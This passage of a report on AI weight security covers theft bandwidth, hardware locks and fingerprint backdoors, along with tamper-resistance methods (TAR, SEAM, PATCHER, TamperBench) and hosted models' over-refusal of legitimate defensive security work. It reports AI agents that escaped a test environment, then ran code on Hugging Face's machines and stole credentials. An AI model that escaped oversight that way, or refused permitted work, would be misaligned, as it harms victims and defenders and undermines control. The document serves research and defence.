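where M is the size of the weights, c is how many times smaller compression makes them, E is the data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts and s is the share of that data that can carry stolen weights. Suppose a thief has 1,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day (about 30 kilobytes) and can hide weights in a tenth of it. That is 3 megabytes a day, so a terabyte would take over 900 years, or 57 years with 16-fold compression. If each account also receives a one-megabyte image every day, the compressed weights take about 20 months. A service that sends only text is much harder to steal from in this way than one that also sends images or video.

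Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a model's answers for hidden data. A language model usually picks each token using pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. A separate, isolated server that knows the seed can work out which token the model should have picked. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, which creates mismatches. Honest answers also contain a few mismatches because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the thief can hide data only among those.

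In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, this method left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for theft. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take an estimated 200 days or more instead of one, assuming the thief doesn't compress the weights. With 16-fold compression, it would take less than two weeks, which is still long enough for a security team to respond. The method works only if the attacker doesn't control the checking server.

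RAND's experts disagreed sharply about traffic limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate users. For its fourth security level, RAND suggested limiting outgoing data each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, enough to send ten pages a day to about 4,600 people. This would be more than enough for a research group but far too little for a popular chatbot, which explains why the experts disagreed.

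*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests easing the conflict by compressing the answers, since text generally compresses better than weights. For the most capable models, it proposes a stricter arrangement in which a weaker model writes the full text and asks the strong model questions, and the strong model replies with only a few bits. Users of the strong model would then depend on how well the weaker one asks questions.

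A forensic watermark (a hidden mark in the weights) can't undo a theft, but it can help the developer show where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues found this the most attractive of the defences they tested because it was cheap and fairly hard to remove.

### Weights on a customer's machine

The best-known leaks of advanced models began with copies that developers had given to others, not with break-ins at the developers' data centres. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

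Developers who put AI models in mobile apps often leave them easy to copy. For a 2021 study, Zhichuang Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University searched 46,753 popular Android apps for AI models. Of the apps that contained them, 41% did not protect them, so anyone could copy the model from the app's installation file. The researchers also used fairly simple techniques to extract models from 66% of the apps that had some protection. An app has to decrypt its model before using it, and someone who controls the phone can then read the model from memory. The figures are now old, and these were small models for tasks such as recognising faces and bank cards, but an ordinary app has to decrypt a larger model too.

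A developer can instead try to make a copied model useless on other machines. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. One of them, "hard locking", scrambles the weights with a key derived from a physical property of the authorised chip. One property they tried was the number of clock cycles the chip takes to perform certain operations. Without the key, the model produces random guesses.

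The strength of a hard lock depends on how many keys are possible. Clock timings gave fewer than 20 bits, or at most about a million possible keys. Testing one key on a small image model took about 1.3 seconds, so one computer could try them all in about 16 days, and 100 computers could do so in four hours. The pattern in a chip's memory when it is switched on gave more than 256 bits, which is far too many possibilities to guess, but current firmware doesn't give software access to it.

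"Soft locking" trains a model to work well in one hardware configuration and badly in another. The training minimises

`L(f_a(x), y) + λ(ε − L(f_u(x), y))²`

where L measures the error, f_a is the model in the authorised configuration and f_u is the model in the unauthorised one. The first part rewards correct answers on authorised hardware. The second part pushes the error on other hardware towards a high target, ε, and λ sets how much this matters. In one test, a locked image model was right 94% of the time in the authorised configuration and about 10% of the time elsewhere, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. In a different test, where the two configurations stored numbers in different formats, the lock failed badly. The authorised version lost 41 percentage points of accuracy, and the unauthorised one did only 6 points worse than that.

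Software can also imitate the authorised hardware. When Clifford and colleagues tried this with a language model, the model ran at just over half its normal speed. That slowdown might deter a business with many users, but would do little to deter a spy.

Neither lock offers much protection against a customer who has the authorised chip. Clifford and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights but not the right hardware. A customer has both, and may be able to read the original weights from memory after the computer unscrambles a hard-locked model. The locks are more useful if a thief copies the file from an honest customer's server, and in that case they benefit both the customer and the developer.

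### Downloadable models that ask for permission

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious scheme in which anyone could download a model and run it privately, but the model would work properly only if the developer approved each query. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", where "loyal" means loyal to the developer, whom the paper calls the model's owner.

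Before each query, the user's computer would send the developer a code calculated from the input, and the developer would return a permission token valid only for that input. If the program simply checked the token and then ran the model, a user who had the whole program could find the check and delete it, as people have done with copy protection in ordinary software for decades. The check therefore has to be mixed into the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it ruins the model.

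Cheng and colleagues proved that no such scheme can be perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved queries, because the attacker can reconstruct the model from its answers. They also calculated that the number of approved answers a developer can safely allow grows in proportion to `(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²`, where d measures the model's complexity, ε is the error that a copier would accept and δ is the chance that the copy's error exceeds ε. If a copier will accept twice the error, the developer has to cut the limit to about a quarter.

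They compared several ways to build the scheme:

- Obfuscation scrambles the program so that the check is hard to find. It costs almost nothing to run, but a determined attacker may be able to undo it.
- Trusted hardware keeps the check and the weights where the user can't read them. This is stronger if the hardware works as its maker claims.
- Fully homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with encrypted weights, so they never become readable. It is typically 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, which rules out large language models. The developer also has to decrypt every answer, so the user would give up much of the privacy that running the model locally was meant to provide.

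OML 1.0, the version Cheng and colleagues built, detects unreported use of a model but doesn't block it. They trained a model on secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints. A company that offers the model to the public must report its use and put down a deposit. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the secret answer and there is no matching record of the query, the company loses its deposit. A company that fails to report 5% of its queries would have a better than 99% chance of being caught by 100 such questions. But inspectors can't question a model that someone runs in private, so OML 1.0 may help a developer get paid without doing much to prevent secret misuse.

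A fingerprint is technically a backdoor. It may be harmless, but the model's user has to trust the developer that there are no others. The stricter versions of OML add another danger, because without a valid token the model may give degraded answers instead of refusing to run. Cheng and colleagues suggest hospitals as users, and a slightly wrong diagnosis is much worse for a hospital than an error message.

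### What the customer gives up

A company that hosts a secret model on its own server can't inspect the weights, so it can't run backdoor scans that need them or fine-tune the model to fix a flaw. It may also be unable to check whether the encrypted package contains an unsafe model file. If the developer's key server goes down, the company may lose access to the model. Because these measures restrict the server's owner, most of the older complaints about locked computers apply to them.

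A sealed area can also hide an attacker. In 2025 the security company Akamai described how malware could run inside a protected area of Windows memory, where security tools can't read it. An attacker would first have to get code approved for that area or find a flaw in code already approved. That makes it harder to abuse than Sony BMG's rootkit, which hid anything with the right name, but once malware is inside, defenders have a similar problem finding it.

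Google commissioned the security consultancy NCC Group to study built-in AI features on laptops and phones. In *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), NCC Group warned that AI chips need complicated drivers and other software, which give attackers more to attack. This also applies to open models that use the same chips. Customers of a locked AI service also depend on one vendor in an emergency. NCC Group compared this with a newly discovered flaw in a web browser. A company that can choose its software might switch browsers for a few days, while a company tied to one vendor has to wait for the repair.

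Google had an interest in the question because its AI is harder to sell on a laptop with a rival's AI built in. NCC Group also admitted that it had not yet seen the dangers of lock-in arise in AI and was reasoning from other technologies. The loss of control is certain, but it is unclear how often it leads to harm. There is still little public evidence of a company suffering a break-in because it couldn't inspect an encrypted model.

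A developer could avoid some of these drawbacks by publishing the program that loads and runs the weights while keeping the weights secret. The customer could then check that the program doesn't send data out, and could put the whole server behind its own firewall. These steps would make spying much harder, though they wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the model.

### When the operator is the one locked out

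The same hardware can protect a user from the company that runs the server. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the best-known example. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only a server running software Apple has published can read it. Apple says the servers delete the data after answering and have no remote login that would let its staff look at requests. It has also released tools that let researchers run the server software on their own Macs and look for flaws.

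Because the restricted servers are Apple's own, phone owners lose no control over their devices and gain some assurance about a computer they could never have inspected. They still have to trust Apple a good deal, because it makes the servers' chips and writes the phone software that checks them. But to secretly change the server software, Apple would have to get past a check that outsiders can study, which is better than relying on a privacy policy.

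Physical attacks threaten both uses of trusted hardware. In autumn 2025, several university teams showed that someone with physical access to an Intel or AMD server could defeat its protection by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000. Some teams extracted the keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer look protected, and a developer's key server would then send it the key that decrypts the weights. The chipmakers replied that their products were not meant to stop physical attacks.

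This answer is reasonable for a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers, but it doesn't help a developer that fears its own customer, who can open the server in private and take as long as necessary. The same problem affects proposals to use attestation to limit what a chip may compute.

The amount an attacker gains from one success also differs. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to make it hard for an attacker to steer a chosen person's requests to a particular server. Someone who tampered with one machine would therefore see only the requests that happened to reach it, and only until Apple found out. But an attacker who copies the weights from one customer's server has the whole model and never needs to break in again.

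## Restrictions against modifying the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control who has them, but it can try to limit how people modify them. Many companies choose an open-weight model because they can fine-tune it, but people can also use fine-tuning to remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

*Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models from which people have deliberately removed every safeguard. Hundreds of these are versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. In those tests, OpenAI itself fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than other existing models. Few developers report doing this, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight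 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such a test before release.

Developers have a legal as well as a moral reason to restrict modification of their models' weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) points out that the law expects developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. A developer whose model criminals can easily customise might be liable for what they do with it.

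Owners can also benefit from weights that resist modification, because fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes accidentally weakens a model's refusals. A company that trains a customer-service model on its own records probably doesn't want it to start answering questions about poisons.

### Training against simulated attacks

Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed an early version of the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). They wanted weights that would be as harmless as possible even if an attacker obtained them, and they tried to make a language model hard to fine-tune for extracting people's demographic details from text.

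Tamirisa and colleagues built on this with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, first to suppress its knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons and then, separately, to protect its refusals. TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

`λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)`

Here attack(θ) means the weights after someone has fine-tuned them on harmful material, and E is an average over many such attacks. L_TR is high if the attack has broken the safeguard. L_retain is high if the model has become worse at ordinary text or if its internal activity on that text has drifted from what it was before. The two λs set how much each term counts.

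For dangerous knowledge, the training works like this:

1. The developer first suppresses the knowledge by an ordinary method, which fine-tuning could easily undo.
2. It copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful material for 64 steps.
3. It measures how well the safeguard has survived at several points along the way, and which changes to the copy's weights would have helped.
4. It makes those changes to the original weights, along with changes that preserve ordinary ability, and throws the copy away.
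5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 about 750 times.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When training rewarded a high error for the attacker, the model learned to make the error rise sharply at the start of the attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding the model for being uncertain about the dangerous subject after a simulated attack, with its predictions spread as evenly as possible over all possible next tokens. For refusals, they instead rewarded the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

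"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested the knowledge safeguard with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. The unprotected model got 70.5% of the biosecurity questions right. The TAR model got 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With the best of the other methods tested, the score rose back to 61.3%.

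TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded about 64% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Other researchers then found that TAR's resistance to longer attacks depended on the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to a bug in a software library, which had caused their test attacks to use only orders that the safeguard had been trained against. After they fixed it, the safeguard still consistently resisted attacks of 500 steps, but not of 1,000. A defence of this kind is easy to overestimate because the people who build it also choose the attacks used to test it.

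### Making harmful training destructive

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, take a different approach called SEAM. They accept that an attacker may succeed in changing the weights, and try to ensure that the changes ruin the model. SEAM minimises

`L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd`

The self-destructive part is L_sd. It compares two gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. One gradient, g_a, comes from harmful examples and the other, g_b, from ordinary ones. L_sd is the cosine of the angle between them:

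`L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (|g_a| × |g_b|)`

The cosine similarity between the gradient of the error on harmful examples (g_a) and the gradient of the error on ordinary examples (g_b) is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, so a step of size η on harmful examples changes the error on ordinary examples by roughly −η × (g_a · g_b). Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_a = (1, 0) and g_b = (−0.5, 0.8). A step of size 0.1 would cut the error on harmful examples by about 0.1 and raise the error on ordinary examples by about 0.05. The same principle applies to a real model with billions of weights, so when the gradients conflict in this way, an attacker who trains the model on harmful examples also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

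A short attack might finish before doing much damage. L_ul therefore pushes the model further from harmful answers in advance, so that an attacker needs more steps to reach them. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it usable. Without L_up, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing.

Wang and colleagues measured harmfulness on a scale of 0 to 100 and general ability as the average of four standard tests. Their strongest fine-tuning attack raised the harmfulness of an unprotected Llama-2-7B from 5 to about 80 and left its general ability at 50. After the same attack, the protected model scored 0 for harmfulness and 27 for general ability. After a slightly weaker attack, the protected model responded to a question about poisons with a long string of words like "to", "the" and "you".

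The damage was hard to reverse. Retraining a ruined model for 50 passes over 10,000 examples raised its general ability score only from 24.5 to 25.8.

However, SEAM alone barely protected against one known kind of tampering that doesn't depend on harmful fine-tuning. The attack succeeded 98% of the time on the protected model, compared with 99% on the original. Extra training on more varied refusals cut the protected model's rate to 36%. Wang and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they say further research should look at attacks designed to get around SEAM.

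### How the defences did in TamperBench

Each of these papers used its own attacks and measures of harm, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

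Of the nine kinds of tampering, two were fine-tuning on harmless data, to imitate accidental tampering by an honest user. Six were malicious fine-tuning, and the last disturbed the model's internal activity while it was answering. For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and reported the most harmful result. This is a tougher test than a single fixed attack, and more realistic, because a real attacker can also try again.

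The researchers scored safety with the StrongREJECT benchmark, which rates each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They scored usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general test. A result counted only if tampering had lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. Without this rule, some tampered models would have looked dangerous while being nearly useless. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers maximised only its harmfulness.

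None of the 21 models withstood the tests. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 (higher is worse), and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters did no better.

The released TAR model did best of the five defended models, lowering the worst result by 0.12. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone tampered with it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Roughly 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. A defence called CRL kept the model's ability and reduced accidental harm, with an average harm score of 0.26 instead of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, but it made almost no difference against malicious fine-tuning.

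Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. TAR lowered the average harm after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9% but still left them easy to misuse. SEAM wasn't among the seven, but SDD, a related method also meant to make a model's answers worse as an attacker trains it, made almost no difference to harmfulness on two of the three models.

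Some defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a weak attack resembles an honest company fine-tuning on data that contains a few bad examples, so these methods may be more useful for preventing accidents than for stopping criminals.

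For now, people can remove the safeguards of open-weight models at low cost. Hossain and colleagues cite *Open Technical Problems* as finding that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers test them.

### An attempt to scale up the training

One likely reason that such defences fail is that the simulated attacks are too short. Longer ones are expensive if every training step needs a new one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method called PATCHER that gets around this by using each attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to minimise

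`α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)`

where L is the error on a set of safe answers to harmful requests. The first part asks the model to refuse even when the attacker's change is added to its weights, and the second asks it to refuse as it is. The developers used α = 0.5 and repeated the cycle 15 times, with a new δ each time.

They argue mathematically that training becomes more accurate as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one, and that reusing δ for a while adds only a small error. Their experimental results are roughly consistent with this. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but going further helped little.

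In the main test, an attacker fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful answers and maths problems. On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 18% of the time against PATCHER and 56% against ordinary safety training. The model protected by PATCHER learned the maths about as well as the one with ordinary safety training. When the attacker used a less familiar set of harmful examples, the success rates were closer, at 71% against PATCHER and 76% against ordinary safety training. PATCHER's advantage also shrank as the attacker's dataset grew.

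PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. A parallel version took 1.55 times as long but needed about 2.6 times the memory. These requirements are practical for a developer, and the results on familiar attacks are promising. However, the results come from PATCHER's own creators, whose main tests used a default attack, whereas TamperBench searches for the most damaging one.

### What a successful lock would cost the owner

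If one of these methods eventually works, a company that downloads the model would have a restriction inside its own copy that it can't see or remove. The weights would have no equivalent of the developer mode that a Chromebook's owner can turn on. They would also have no key, so the developer couldn't unlock the company's copy and could only send a different one.

Making a model's weights harder to modify can reduce its performance. In Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, and TamperBench found a much larger loss. SEAM lowered scores by between 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B and 6.3 points on a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters. These losses occur even if the model's owner never fine-tunes it.

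Wang and colleagues tested one SEAM model for wrongful refusals. It refused 16% of safe requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 24% for the original model. After further training on sensitive but harmless questions, the rate fell to 8%, and the model still refused 98% of unsafe requests. An owner can therefore fix at least this fault without triggering the model's self-destruct mechanism.

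Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also seems to work. Two TAR models improved by four or five points on economics questions after training on economics texts, without regaining much dangerous knowledge. A SEAM model fine-tuned on school maths scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the original.

It is less clear how these restrictions affect owners whose legitimate work is close to a blocked subject. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that honest users must keep material on that subject out of their fine-tuning data or they may get a poor model. This would be awkward for a security company that wants to train a model on malware reports, or for a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses. A little such material may be safe, since a SEAM model kept its general ability when a fifth of the examples in a dataset were harmful. But nobody seems to have tested how much a real defensive dataset would damage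 a model.

It may also be hard to predict which subjects will make a model collapse. Wang and colleagues trained one SEAM model using seven categories of harmful content, and it still collapsed when they attacked it with other categories. This helps prevent misuse, but an owner couldn't tell from a list of blocked subjects which others would also trigger a collapse.

If a model collapses completely, an honest owner suffers little lasting harm because they will notice and can go back to the original file. Partial damage is more worrying. After a moderate attack, one SEAM model's general ability had dropped by about 8 points, yet its sample answers were still fluent. A company that accidentally caused this much damage might deploy the model without realising it had become less reliable.

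TAR might make backdoors harder to remove, though this is only an inference. An owner would probably try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model. TAR is designed to make a chosen behaviour survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, so it might also preserve an unwanted behaviour near the protected one. The economics and refusal results suggest that it needn't block every change. Finding out whether it preserves backdoors would take an experiment, and none seems to have been published.

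A dishonest supplier is a bigger concern. TAR's formula doesn't require the protected behaviour to be a refusal, so a supplier could in principle plant a backdoor and then train the weights to keep it despite the buyer's attempts to repair the model. If tamper resistance improves, buyers will have more reason to care who trained a model, because they'll be less able to correct it afterwards.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

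A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering it out of the data used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Training a model to refuse leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

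Filtering the training data suits most owners better than a trap that interferes with fine-tuning, because a company can still repair or adapt the model in the usual way. A laboratory with a good reason to study a missing subject can add it from its own documents, but so can an attacker with the same documents. Filtering should therefore work better against people who lack expert material than against a well-equipped group.

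Filtering training data well is difficult. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a supposedly harmless dataset they had used to preserve TAR's general ability contained a lot of the material they were trying to suppress, which had left their first models open to attack through prompts alone. A developer filtering a whole pretraining dataset has far more text to check and must decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training. If it misses something, it may have to start again.

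Filtering training data probably suits some subjects better than others. Instructions for growing a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, and most users would never need them. But knowledge of software flaws is spread through ordinary programming advice, and a coding agent needs it to write safe code. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt or giving the model a search tool. TamperBench covers only defences based on refusal, so their poor results are not evidence for or against filtering.

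### Signed weights

If the owner's main worry is that someone else will alter the model, a simpler solution is for the developer to sign the weight file and for the owner's computer to check the signature before loading it, as code signing does for programs. Changing even one weight makes the check fail, so the check would catch a backdoor like Tanveer's if someone had added it after signing.

Unlike TAR or SEAM, a signature doesn't make the weights harder to change. The company in the laptop example could fine-tune the model on its own code, test the result, sign it with its own key and configure its servers to load only files signed with that key. Pixel owners do something similar when they install another operating system and lock the phone again. The owner sets the restriction, which doesn't reduce the model's ability or interfere with repairs.

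A company that signs its model weights has to manage the signing key carefully. If every employee who can fine-tune a model can also sign it, the signature won't stop a disloyal employee, so a second person should approve each release. Converting the weights to a smaller format also changes the file, so whoever converts them has to sign the new version. The signature check normally happens only when the model loads, so it won't catch an intruder who later alters the weights in memory.

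A signature doesn't show that the model was safe when the developer signed it, and a criminal who wants a model without safeguards can ignore the signature on his own machine. Signing protects the owner's host from unwanted changes, while TAR, SEAM and filtering are mainly meant to protect third parties from the owner. A developer worried about both threats would need signing and at least one of the other methods.

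## Hosted models that refuse security work or are withdrawn

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers doesn't need tamper-resistant weights, because its users never get the weights. It can screen each request or withdraw the model without touching the customer's computer. But a company that relies on a hosted model for defence can lose access when it needs the model most, because a safeguard misclassifies its work as an attack or because a government orders the provider to withdraw the model.

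### How a provider turns a request down

Suppose a security analyst at the company in the laptop example finds a suspicious script on a server and asks a hosted model what it does. The provider knows which account sent the request, whether it has verified the owner, and what access it has granted. A classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous content, may block the request. If the request gets through, the model may still decline because its developer trained it to refuse such requests. If the model answers, a classifier can check the answer too. Later, the provider may search stored conversations for patterns of misuse and close the account.

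Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how these layers work in Claude Fable 5, which the company released on 9 June 2026. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", someone who tricks a classifier slightly will usually reach only harmless or borderline material. Anthropic made the margin much larger than in its earlier models so that it could offer Fable's other abilities widely, and accepted that this would frustrate users. If a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request.

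Removing one safeguard may change little if another stops the same requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with all its safeguards on. OpenAI removes the outer filters for approved defenders in a tier called Daybreak Blue, but Sol still completed only 2.0% under those conditions, presumably because its training made it refuse the rest. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

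These figures don't measure everyday defence. For example, one of OpenAI's sample requests was for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies, which would be as useful to a thief as to a security tester.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment attacked Hugging Face. They uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the company processes datasets, which let them run code on one of its machines. Over a weekend they stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion.

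Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the log of more than 17,000 events that the attackers had left, and began with advanced hosted models. But the log was full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the attackers had used to control their programs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

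Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The team used the model to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

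Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a capable model they can run themselves. Vetting matters even if the machine has no network access, because a model with a backdoor could leave something out of the timeline. The company also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was passing its feedback to the providers.

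David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He would be right if attackers could get as much help from GLM-5.2 as from the best hosted models, which depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

One case can show that safeguards sometimes block a real investigation and that an open-weight model can be good enough to take over, but not how often this happens. Hugging Face didn't report how much time it lost to the blocked requests, and its comparison of hours with days is between using AI and not using it. It also has a commercial interest in open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had already opposed restricting them. OpenAI had offered vetted defenders fewer refusals since February,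 but it is unclear from Hugging Face's account whether it had applied. A smaller company might not have had the hardware or staff to run GLM-5.2.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public measurement of how often models refuse legitimate security work. It uses 2,390 requests from a competition in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students were all doing permitted defensive work, but the models refused 12.2% of their requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

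The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (making its settings more secure), 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, but none of those about analysing logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. A request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than such words alone, so the models weren't just matching a list of forbidden words.

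The models more often refused students who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's role as a defender, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers resubmitted the first group of requests without those mentions, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues see this as a failure to take permission into account, but the models had no way to check it, and an attacker can also claim to be a defender. In one refused request, a student asked for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. A provider has good reason to want more than the student's word before helping with that.

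The researchers detected refusals automatically, by searching for phrases such as "I can't help". When three of them read 200 answers, they counted refusals in 35%, while the automatic method had counted 50%. They therefore call their rates upper bounds. The overall rate may not be overstated, however, because refusals were much more common in those 200 answers than in the full set. The published agreement figures imply that the method wrongly flagged 35 of the 100 answers it flagged and missed 5 refusals among the 100 it didn't. If the same error rates held in the full set, the two kinds of error would roughly cancel out, and the true rate would still be about 12%.

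The bigger weakness is that all three models date from 2024. There seems to be no comparable public figure for the models defenders use now. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still meet high refusal rates, and OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work.

### A hypothetical filter

Even an accurate filter will block mostly honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 people each send one request, and one of those requests is malicious. A filter that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones would block about 50 legitimate requests and at most one malicious one.

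| | Requests | Blocked on average | Let through on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Legitimate | 999 | about 50 | about 949 |

The filter blocks about 50 legitimate users for every 0.9 attackers, so fewer than 2% of the people it blocks are malicious. It is still worth using if letting one attacker through would do more than about 55 times as much harm as blocking one legitimate user (50 divided by 0.9). Help with a pandemic virus would easily exceed that threshold, but help finding a common website flaw might not, especially if a search engine would turn up the same advice. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, reduces the harm from each mistaken block.

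The chance of at least one filter mistake grows with the number of requests. If mistakes were independent, a defender who sent 20 requests during an incident would have a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block, and an attacker who rephrased a malicious request seven times would have about an even chance of getting it through. But real mistakes aren't independent, and a filter that blocks one page of an attack log will probably block the next page too, which is worse for the defender. An attacker who keeps trying also gives the provider more chances to notice and close the account.

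### Verified defenders

If a provider knows who its honest users are, it can block fewer of them without weakening the filter for everyone else. Suppose 40 of the 50 people wrongly blocked in the hypothetical example can prove they are defenders, and the provider lets them bypass the filter. It then blocks about 10 legitimate users and still blocks the same 0.9 attackers, provided no attacker also gets verified.

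OpenAI began such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It offered individuals an automated identity check and gave a few organisations more permissive models. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected companies, through Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI widened its programme that month to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

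In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier doubted that Mythos was as exceptional as its limited release suggested. He pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found it comparable to GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. In AISI's simulation of a multi-step attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, but ten attempts are too few to tell the models apart. Mythos was also very expensive to run, and Schneier thought Anthropic lacked the computing resources for a general release.

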